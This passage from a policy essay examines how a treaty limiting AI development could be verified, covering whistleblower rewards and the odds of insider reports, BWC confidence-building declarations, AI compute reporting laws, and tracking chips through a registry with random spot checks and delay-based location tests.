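A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, however good the informant's evidence. *Article X*, another version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, requires only a majority of the council. The website accompanies a book that argues for such a treaty.

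Neither version includes rewards. Scher and colleagues mention rewards as an option but worry that governments would see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country. Scher's later paper is more favorable and suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the informant 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), it paid over $255 million to 47 people that year and had paid more than $2.2 billion since the program began.

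The payments vary widely. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid a little over $60 million to 48 people. It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August it had paid more than $88 million to 25 people (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Despite that title, the totals average about $3.5 million a person, against $1.3 million the year before. Someone deciding whether to give up a career and a country could not count on sums this unpredictable. An AI agreement would also need its own funding for rewards, because a secret training run does not produce a fine from which to pay the informant. Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that others can confirm, to discourage people from making them up. That is sensible, but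 it leaves honest informants unpaid whenever the accused state blocks the investigation.

### The odds that somebody talks

A simple formula gives a sense of how likely a report is. Suppose N people know about a violation and each has the same small chance p of reporting it in any year, regardless of what the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). For small p this is close to exp(−pNt), and the chance of at least one report is

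1 − exp(−pNt)

The expected number of reports is pNt. If 1,000 people know (N) and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting (p), then over two years (t) the expected number is two, and the chance of at least one report is 86 percent.

That 0.1 percent is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated a rate of roughly 4 in a million, at which the chance of a report from the same 1,000 people in two years would be less than 1 percent. Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have been exposed by now. He chose numbers that favored the conspirators to make his argument hard to dispute, so his rate is meant as a minimum.

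Grimes derived it from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program for spying on internet users. Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was producing unsound forensic evidence. For each case, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. The last column below shows each rate applied to 1,000 people over two years.

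| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Reports per million people per year | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.8% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.8% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 39% |

The 30,000 people in the first row are the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the number who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and 1,000 people would have a 56 percent chance of producing a report in two years.

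Another error works in the opposite direction, because the sample consists of three secrets that came out and none that people kept. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can correct for this, because nobody can count the secrets that haven't come out. Grimes acknowledges the problem but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but he has no data to show it. Hagen adds that the cases have little in common. Snowden took extraordinary risks, while the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals.

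Hagen discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three men was a conspirator, and replies that they still worked inside the institutions concerned. This is encouraging for verification because N then includes colleagues who might discover a violation by accident as well as those who commit it. But it also makes N very hard to estimate.

Grimes's model also has mathematical problems. When he let the number of conspirators shrink as they died, his curves for the total chance of exposure eventually fell, although an exposed secret stays exposed. Robbins found this mistake and thinks it makes little difference to the conclusions. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol noted that statisticians had published models for changing probabilities in 1972. Grimes's later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy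 theories*, adds up the risk over time instead. His original formula also allows for at most one expected leak per year, however many people know the secret. With 1,000 people and a 0.1 percent chance per year that each leaks it, the formula gives a 72 percent chance of exposure over two years, when it should be 86 percent.

So nobody has a good estimate of p. The formula is still useful for comparing projects, because it shows how much harder a secret is to keep when more people share it for longer.

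### Why silence is easier than the formula suggests

People in a secret project usually know only part of it. Dentith gives the example of NSA staff who processed data without knowing that it had been obtained illegally. An electrician who wires a hall full of chips may not know that the owner never declared it. Perhaps 50 of the 1,000 people on a project understand that it breaks an agreement. At a reporting rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of them reports it within two years is under 10 percent. The program that Baker and colleagues propose would partly address this. If the electrician can read the declaration and see that the hall is missing, more people are in a position to report it.

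The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but the same fear or patriotism can silence everyone at once. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody in a project will ever talk, and that otherwise each member has a 0.2 percent chance per year of reporting. The average rate is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a report from 1,000 people over two years drops from 86 percent to 49 percent, and adding more people cannot raise it above 50 percent.

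A government can also admit only staff it has vetted and keep them under surveillance, as intelligence agencies have long done. Punishing one informant discourages the rest. *Constructing unknowers, destroying whistleblowers* describes this effect in ordinary workplaces, where the penalties are much milder than prison. A ban might make the remaining researchers even more loyal. Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. The people who left would tend to be the law-abiding ones, who were also the most likely to report.

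Scher and colleagues hope that people in a secret AI project will report it because they fear what they are building. There is some evidence that AI researchers will act on such fears. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. But Kokotajlo was risking money in a country with a free press, so his case is weak evidence of what researchers would do if they were risking prison.

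Finally, Grimes assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, which his own third case contradicts. Whitehurst's superiors ignored the several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. Hagen notes that confessions to taking part in famous assassinations have not settled those cases either, since many are plainly dubious and it is hard to tell which deserve attention. If the recipients believe and act on only one report in four, the 86 percent in the first example falls to 39 percent. An informant who can name a building is more likely to be believed, since others can check it.

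### How many people need to know

The teams that build leading AI models have been large enough to make secrecy difficult. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named in their technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as data center staff and suppliers. If 300 people on a project knew about a violation and each had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one report within two years.

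The wider profession is small enough to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Scher puts the number relevant to the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 40 interviews per working day, which an international agency could manage. Interviewing all 70,000 as often would take 560 a day. The draft treaty would also let verifiers track where researchers work, much as Rotblat wanted scientists' organizations to do. Article IX of the version in *If Anyone Builds It* would let them track researchers' whereabouts too, a serious intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong.

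Some specialties, such as hardware security, are even smaller. A state would need hardware security experts to defeat monitoring devices built into chips. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. A verifier could give most of the leading experts a chance to report.

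Automating AI research could make insider reports less likely. Companies are automating their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few or no human researchers. If automation cut the number of people who know about the project from 1,000 to 50, the chance of a report over two years would fall from 86 percent to about 10 percent. If it also shortened the project to six months, the chance would be 2.5 percent. To restore the 86 percent chance with 50 people over two years, a whistleblower program would have to raise each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.1 percent to 2 percent.

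Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as leaders, construction and maintenance workers, and staff who oversee the AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do research to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating state could remove this behavior or leave it out of training, but a person would have to do or order that, and could then reveal it.

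A small biological project is already in this position. If a dozen people secretly grow a pathogen for two years, the chance that any of them reports it is about 2 percent at the 0.1 percent rate. An informant would be extremely valuable because there may be no other evidence, but an agreement could not depend on one coming forward.

### Legal protection in late 2026

The law protects AI employees unevenly, and mainly when they report to authorities in their own country or bloc. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches to their employer, national authorities or EU bodies. Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act explicitly extends these rules to breaches of the act. But the act does not apply to AI built solely for military or national security purposes, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

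California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing employees who manage safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover the electrician or the purchasing clerk, who might be the first to notice a hidden data center. A federal bill could weaken the state's rules. A draft from June 2026 would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

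The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by a fast-track procedure in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public.

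That last category fills a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report that someone has broken the law. In 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. If governments wrote an agreement into their own laws, a forbidden training run would be a crime, which would remove much of this problem. Retaliation would still be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove which account is true.

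None of these laws lists a foreign government or an international agency as a body to which employees may safely report. Such a report might even be illegal. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export that needs a license, so an engineer who gave technical details to an agency with Chinese staff could break them. A treaty would therefore have to change national law to make its reporting channel safe.

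The SEC accepts tips from other countries and can reward the people who send them. According to Whistleblower Network News, China was among the largest foreign sources of tips in fiscal 2025. But if an engineer in Shanghai reports a fraud, American law cannot protect them from the Chinese authorities.

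## Declarations: what self-reporting can and cannot show

Even a false declaration is more useful to a verifier than no declaration, because it commits the owner to a written account before the owner knows what evidence will turn up. Any later invoice, photograph or witness may contradict that account. The whistleblower program that Baker and colleagues propose also needs declarations, so that employees have something to contradict.

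A duty to declare also reduces what a verifier has to prove. Owning a hall of AI chips is usually legal, and so is keeping anthrax in a laboratory freezer for vaccine tests. Inspectors who found such a site would normally have to show that the work there is forbidden, which in a laboratory may depend on what the staff intend. If states must declare every site of that kind, inspectors need only show that the site exists and was not declared. This matters most in biology, where purpose is hardest to prove. But a government that forgets to declare a university laboratory commits the same violation as one that hides a weapons plant, so an agreement also needs a way to correct honest mistakes.

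The peace research institute SIPRI (2026) suggests a shared ledger that would store the date and hash of each declaration, so that nobody could later replace it with a different version. SIPRI acknowledges that the ledger could not show whether the declaration was complete.

A declaration cannot reveal a site that the state leaves off it. Suppose a country declares 200 laboratories and lies about the work at one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 10 percent chance of picking that one. If the country instead leaves the laboratory off the list, they have no chance of picking it, even if they visit all 200. Better inspections of declared sites therefore give a cheating state more reason to work at undeclared ones.

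Verifiers can estimate how many sites a declaration omits by compiling their own list. Suppose a country declares 90 data centers, and analysts searching satellite images find 40, of which 36 are on the country's list. The declaration covers nine-tenths of the sites the analysts found, which suggests that the country has about 100 data centers, ten of them undeclared. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The method assumes that undeclared sites are as easy to find as declared ones. A disguised data center is likely to be missing from both lists, so the estimate accounts for careless omissions much better than deliberate ones.

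### What governments report about their laboratories

Members of the BWC have exchanged yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), since 1987. Their official aim, as stated at a 1986 conference, is "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (quoted in Feakes, 2023, *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*).

A full return consists of a cover page and six forms. Form A covers national biodefense programs and laboratories with the highest level of containment. The others cover unusual outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons and defense programs, and vaccine factories. Members last changed the forms in 2011, when they deleted one, according to a United Nations transcript. The most detailed questions concern biodefense facilities. For each facility, a government gives the location, the laboratory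 floor area at each containment level, the number of scientists and technicians, the funding, the organisms under study and the papers published in the past year. Outsiders can check several of these answers.

The forms leave out most laboratories below the top containment level. Zakaria and Naik (2025) point out in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* that a weapon could come from one of those laboratories, or from several small laboratories working together.

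Most member states do not submit a return every year. Of the 189 members, SIPRI counts 60 that have done so since 2020, 76 that have reported in some of those years, 18 that last reported before 2020, and 35 that had never reported by mid-2025. Annual returns first reached 100 in 2023, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023). The number has since risen to 113, but 74 of those governments let only other member states read their returns, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* The public could therefore read the returns of 39 countries, about one member in five.

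SIPRI blames missing returns mainly on a shortage of staff. One official may have to collect information from the ministries of health, agriculture, science and defense, and may leave the job before the next return is due. A missing return is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing. A rise in the number of returns doesn't necessarily mean more openness, because supporters of the system encourage first-time participants to start with a partial return, which might contain only a summary of their laws.

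The cover page lets a government tick "nothing to declare" for any form. If a small country has no high-containment laboratory and no biodefense program, that answer is probably true. From a larger country, the same answer could mean that there is nothing to report, that nobody looked, or that the government is hiding something.

Some returns have been plainly misleading, and others incomplete. The Soviet Union submitted CBMs from 1987 while it was running a huge secret weapons program. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The American returns had mentioned neither project. Officials said both were defensive, which may well be true, but a foreign government that discovered them would have had good reason to suspect otherwise.

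*BWC confidence building measures* concludes that CBMs have done little to increase confidence in compliance, because of low participation, restricted access, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis. If nobody checks a declaration against other information, an error in it can go unnoticed for years.

### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group identified 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, 2025). It found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiators then spent more than six years drafting a legally binding protocol.

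The 2001 draft would have made declarations compulsory for biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories, vaccine factories and some other work with dangerous organisms. A new international organization would have visited a random selection of declared sites. If a declaration looked wrong, the organization could have asked for clarification, and a government that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation, including at an undeclared site. The random visits would have tested whether declarations were correct, while investigations could have tested whether they were complete only if someone already had an idea of where to look.

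In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and business secrets at risk. American officials pointed out that many ordinary facilities could produce a weapon and that a cheating state would keep such work away from the declared ones. They did not think any amendment could solve this.

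Supporters, including many European governments, answered that the protocol would be worthwhile even if it missed some violations. They said it would keep a covert program out of a country's best facilities and give other governments a legal right to ask questions and request visits. They also argued that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention were already visiting chemical plants without revealing trade secrets.

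The American argument about undeclared sites was sound, for the same reason that visiting all 200 laboratories in the earlier example would not reveal the missing one. But the United States was comparing the protocol with reliable detection, while the protocol's supporters were comparing it with having no visits. The two sides also disagreed about the risk of visits. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefense program, so each visit carried more of the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe than it did for most of the treaty's other members.

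### The working group since 2022

Negotiators next took up verification seriously in 2022, when the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, and it decides by consensus, so any government can block a result. The group missed its target of finishing in December 2025. The members' annual meeting the following week closed after one day because Russia objected to the procedure, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

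By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had settled the section on CBMs and nearly all the points that future talks on verification might cover, though the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The group is further from success than that percentage suggests, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes, such as those over trade sanctions and the role of consensus. If the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. The last session is due to run for five days from December 7, 2026.

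Even a successful session would not create a verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the draft delegates discussed in December 2025 would set up another working group to develop verification measures and consider making some of them binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process could collapse and leave members where they were in 2021.

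### New proposals for checking the returns

Stiefel and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), look for measures that would reveal more than CBMs but demand less than full verification. They divide the evidence for a weapons program into capacity, capability and intent. Capacity means buildings, equipment, staff and money, and is the easiest of the three to see through CBMs and satellite images. Capability is the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Intent is the hardest to establish and perhaps the most important, since a large biodefense laboratory may have everything a weapons program needs. Their recommendations include better CBMs, trial visits in which experts take samples, and a test of whether AI can find meaningful warning signs in public data. NTI is pursuing a pilot project to test this use of AI.

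Zakaria and Naik, writing for the International Science Council, propose comparing CBMs with reports that governments already submit to the World Health Organization on readiness for disease outbreaks and to the UN Security Council on controls that keep weapons away from terrorists. A laboratory that appears in a health ministry's report but not in the CBM would be worth asking about. The comparison would cost little and could reveal mistakes that arise because ministries don't talk to each other. It would be less effective against deliberate cheating, since a government that hides a laboratory would presumably leave it out of all three reports.

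They would also grade compliance on a scale, so that a poor country with weak laboratory rules would get help instead of being counted as a violator. This is fairer than a yes-or-no judgment, but a rich country with excellent laws, complete paperwork and a secret program could score higher than a poor country with no program.

In September 2025 President Trump surprised other BWC members by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Carnegie saw the speech as a real change of tone by the United States, which had long resisted such proposals. Trump spent less than two minutes on the idea, and no plan accompanied it. In December the State Department's Thomas DiNanno presented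 it in Geneva at an event called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, suggesting that AI could help governments fill in their CBMs, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, a blog on disarmament, DiNanno returned to verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's talks.

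According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, such a system could translate the returns, compare each with the same country's earlier ones, and check them against budgets, procurement notices, patents, scientific papers and public health reports. It might flag a sudden rise in purchases of equipment for handling dangerous microbes, or a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and a government could then use the treaty's existing consultation procedure to ask for an explanation.

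AI systems are now good enough to do much of this reading and comparing, which human analysts have hardly attempted, but they are limited by the records available to them. Unless governments shared their restricted returns, the systems would have access to only about a third of those submitted. They would raise the most questions about open countries, simply because those countries publish the most, and a cheating state could plant false records to mislead them. Even a very capable model could not detect a laboratory that appears in no record. It also could not determine why a laboratory stopped publishing, since a new weapons project and a professor's retirement may leave the same gap. SIPRI adds that the BWC has no body that could judge the systems' findings and no procedure for disputing them.

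### What AI developers have to report

No treaty requires governments to declare their AI computing. In late 2026, the nearest equivalents are domestic laws that apply to companies and mostly concern finished models and their risks.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare training runs. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. It must also keep a record of the compute, training time and energy it used, which the Commission can demand. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The rules do not cover purely military models or models that never reach the European market.

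A separate EU law on energy efficiency requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 350 to 400 H100s, to report their floor area and their electricity and water use every year. The EU publishes only totals, and data centers that serve only defense are exempt. The law exists to save energy, so owners don't have to report how many AI chips they have or what the chips compute.

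California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a false report can itself be an offense. It does not require developers to disclose where their chips are or how many they own. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

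The United States briefly had a broader rule. A 2023 executive order by President Biden told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers can still choose whether to disclose much of what a verifier would want to know. OpenAI, for example, left the hardware and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which developers agree to send regulators detailed safety reports on their most powerful models.

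The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require far more. Governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers and might draw 22 kilowatts, about as much as a public charging post for one electric car. Developers would also have to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the declaration threshold and five years to reach the legal limit. The registration threshold is low because a cheating state could connect many small clusters. But it would also require declarations from universities and small companies, and a verifier would need another source, such as a chip registry, to find those that didn't register.

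### Checking one declaration against four records

In an invented example, a company declares a data center with 20,000 H100s and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. It reports that the site's 120 staff keep the service running and do no research. To cross-check these claims, analysts obtain four kinds of records for the site.

| Record | What the declaration implies | What the analysts find | Possible innocent explanation |
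|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 20,000 chips | Deliveries of 2,750 servers with eight chips each, or 22,000 chips | Spares, or servers sent on to another site |
| Electricity in March | About 12,500 megawatt-hours | 20,000 megawatt-hours | Unusually high demand |
| Staff | Technicians and service engineers | 45 recent recruits who specialize in training large models | They adapt existing models for customers |
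| Publications | None | The 45 recruits wrote 30 papers in the year before they joined and two in the year after | Commercial secrecy |

The electricity estimate is again based on 1.4 kilowatts for each chip at full power, with an assumed average of 60 percent of that while the site answers customers' questions. The site would then draw 16.8 megawatts, or about 12,500 megawatt-hours over the 744 hours of March. The bills show 7,500 megawatt-hours more than that, enough to run about 5.4 million chip-hours at full power. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the extra electricity could have supported a training run of nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2,000 extra chips are a separate worry because, in a hidden room elsewhere, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

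None of these discrepancies proves a violation, but together they are harder to explain away because a single explanation has to account for them all. If the extra chips are spares on a shelf, they didn't use the electricity. High customer demand would account for the electricity but not for the new recruits. A secret training run would explain most of the findings, but so would a lawful service adapting models for customers, which the company carelessly left out of its declaration. The analysts can now ask for the serial numbers of the missing chips, hourly power readings for March and the names of the largest customers. The company's answers would be new declarations, which somebody could check in turn.

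The analysts may not get the records. Customs offices and power companies hold the most useful ones, and a government that is itself cheating can withhold or falsify them. A careful company could also lie more convincingly by declaring all 22,000 chips, reporting heavy demand and describing the recruits as customer support. The only false statement left would be about what the chips compute, and none of the four records could contradict it. If the company instead trained its model at a second site, bought and staffed through another firm, the records for the first site would match its declaration.

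For a biodefense laboratory, the comparison is weaker. The CBM gives the number of scientists and lists their papers, but it does not cover purchases or electricity. Electricity use would reveal little anyway, because much of it powers ventilation, which runs the same way whatever is in the fermenters. Purchases of growth medium might suggest how much the laboratory produces, but not whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon. If 25 declared scientists had published nothing for two years, an analyst would have reason to ask why, but biodefense laboratories also have lawful reasons to keep results secret.

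## Tracking AI chips from factory to data center

A government can leave a data center off its declaration, but the chips inside came from a factory that has its own records. Chip accounting starts from those records and tracks every relevant AI chip to its owner and location, so that missing chips are noticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Such searches can fail if a state hides its buildings well or spreads one training run over many small sites.

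Tracking is practical because so few companies make the parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC uses them to produce almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies the logic with data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory in one unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could monitor every chip from these plants and that governments could, in the worst case, halt production. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Laboratory equipment has no such bottleneck because many companies make it.

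China is the main exception, because Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, but a state could still under-report the output of a known one. An agreement that included China would therefore need inspectors at Chinese factories as well as at TSMC.

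### One chip's path through a registry

No complete registry exists yet, but it is fairly clear how one would work. An H100 starts as one of about 60 chips on a silicon wafer in Taiwan. The factory tests the chips and rejects some, and inspectors would have to count the rejects too. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers and falsely recorded 1 percent of the chips as scrap, 6,000 working chips would go missing before they got serial numbers. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks.

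Memory sales provide a second way to count chips. Each H100 uses five working stacks of memory, so the 6,000 missing chips would need 30,000 stacks that a memory maker had sold but that were not in any registered chip. To hide the chips, a cheat would have to falsify the books of two companies, probably in two countries.

After packaging, the manufacturer gives the chip a serial number and a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign messages and prove its identity. A server maker mounts eight chips in a server, and the registry links their serial numbers to that server. The buyer then confirms delivery and reports the building and rack where the server stands. In a resale, the seller remains responsible for the chips until the new owner confirms receiving them.

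This rule would target the stage at which chips now tend to disappear. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers usually import chips legally into Malaysia or another third country through a distributor or shell company. They then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company vanishes. A registry would not recover the chips, but it would show who sold them to the shell company.

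A chip's last registry entry records its destruction, which needs a witness. If owners reported 2 percent of a million chips as broken each year, 20,000 chips would leave the registry annually, more than enough for a large secret cluster. Inspectors could check each chip's serial number against its records and watch it being shredded.

### Spot checks

Inspectors could not keep checking every chip, so in 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed checking a random sample. Under this scheme, chips save occasional fingerprints of the model they are training, and inspectors compare the fingerprints on the sampled chips with the owner's account of its training runs. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker compared this idea with the IAEA's checks on declared nuclear material. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centers would cost about as much as the nuclear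 safeguards states already accept, or less.

Suppose that a fraction f of the registered chips is missing or misused and that inspectors draw n chips at random. Each draw misses the problem with probability 1 − f, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of chips are bad, 300 random draws will find at least one bad chip about 95 percent of the time. For other small fractions, the number of draws needed for the same confidence is about 3 divided by the fraction. This number doesn't depend on how many chips a country has. But a secret project needs a certain number of chips, which make up a smaller fraction of a larger total, so finding one takes more draws as the total grows.

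| Chips missing or misused | Draws needed if the registry lists 1 million chips | Draws needed if it lists 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |

The draws also have to be spread over all the chips, which is inconvenient for inspectors who travel. If a million chips are divided equally among 100 data centers, and one center misuses all of its chips, 300 random draws would send inspectors to about 95 sites. Checking 100 chips at each of three sites would also cover 300 chips, but would have only a 3 percent chance of finding the violation. Spreading the draws over time is easier. Drawing 25 chips a month gives the same 95 percent chance after a year, if the violation lasts that long.

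The formula holds only if the list is complete, since random draws miss unregistered chips just as random visits miss undeclared laboratories. Baker found that an early version of the IAEA's system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The formula also assumes that the owner can't predict the draw or swap chips before the inspectors arrive, and that the inspectors recognize every bad chip they draw. If they recognize only half of the bad chips, they need twice as many draws.

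Smugglers have already exploited the last of these conditions. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. In a later case, the FBI accused executives and a contractor of staging fake equipment for auditors, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A label is therefore poor evidence of identity. An inspector could instead have the chip sign a random number with its private key, which takes a fraction of a second and can be done remotely.

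### Measuring distance by delay

The same signature can help establish where a chip is. Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server in that city sends it a random number, the chip returns the number signed, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't in China. This would be true even if the signal traveled by radio, which is about 50 percent faster than light in fiber and would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

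Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Indirect cable routes, network equipment, and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all add delay. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a chip nearby or far away. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest answer, or use servers in several cities and see where their circles overlap. The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is outside China, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time.

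A smuggler can't defeat the test by leaving a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the question to a chip in Shenzhen, because the extra journey would add at least 25 milliseconds. But a smuggler who stole the chip's private key could have the computer in Kuala Lumpur sign for a chip anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. Current chips might be secure enough against a smuggling ring, but a government could afford to ruin hundreds of them while learning to extract the keys.

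A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The missing response would then be a warning sign, but chips in warehouses or broken servers don't respond either. If 1 percent of a million chips were offline on an ordinary day, 10,000 would fail to respond, as many as a large secret cluster might contain. Someone would have to visit the chips that remained offline. Even a correct response shows only where the chip is, and a customer in another country may be using it over the internet.

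### Technology and law in December 2026

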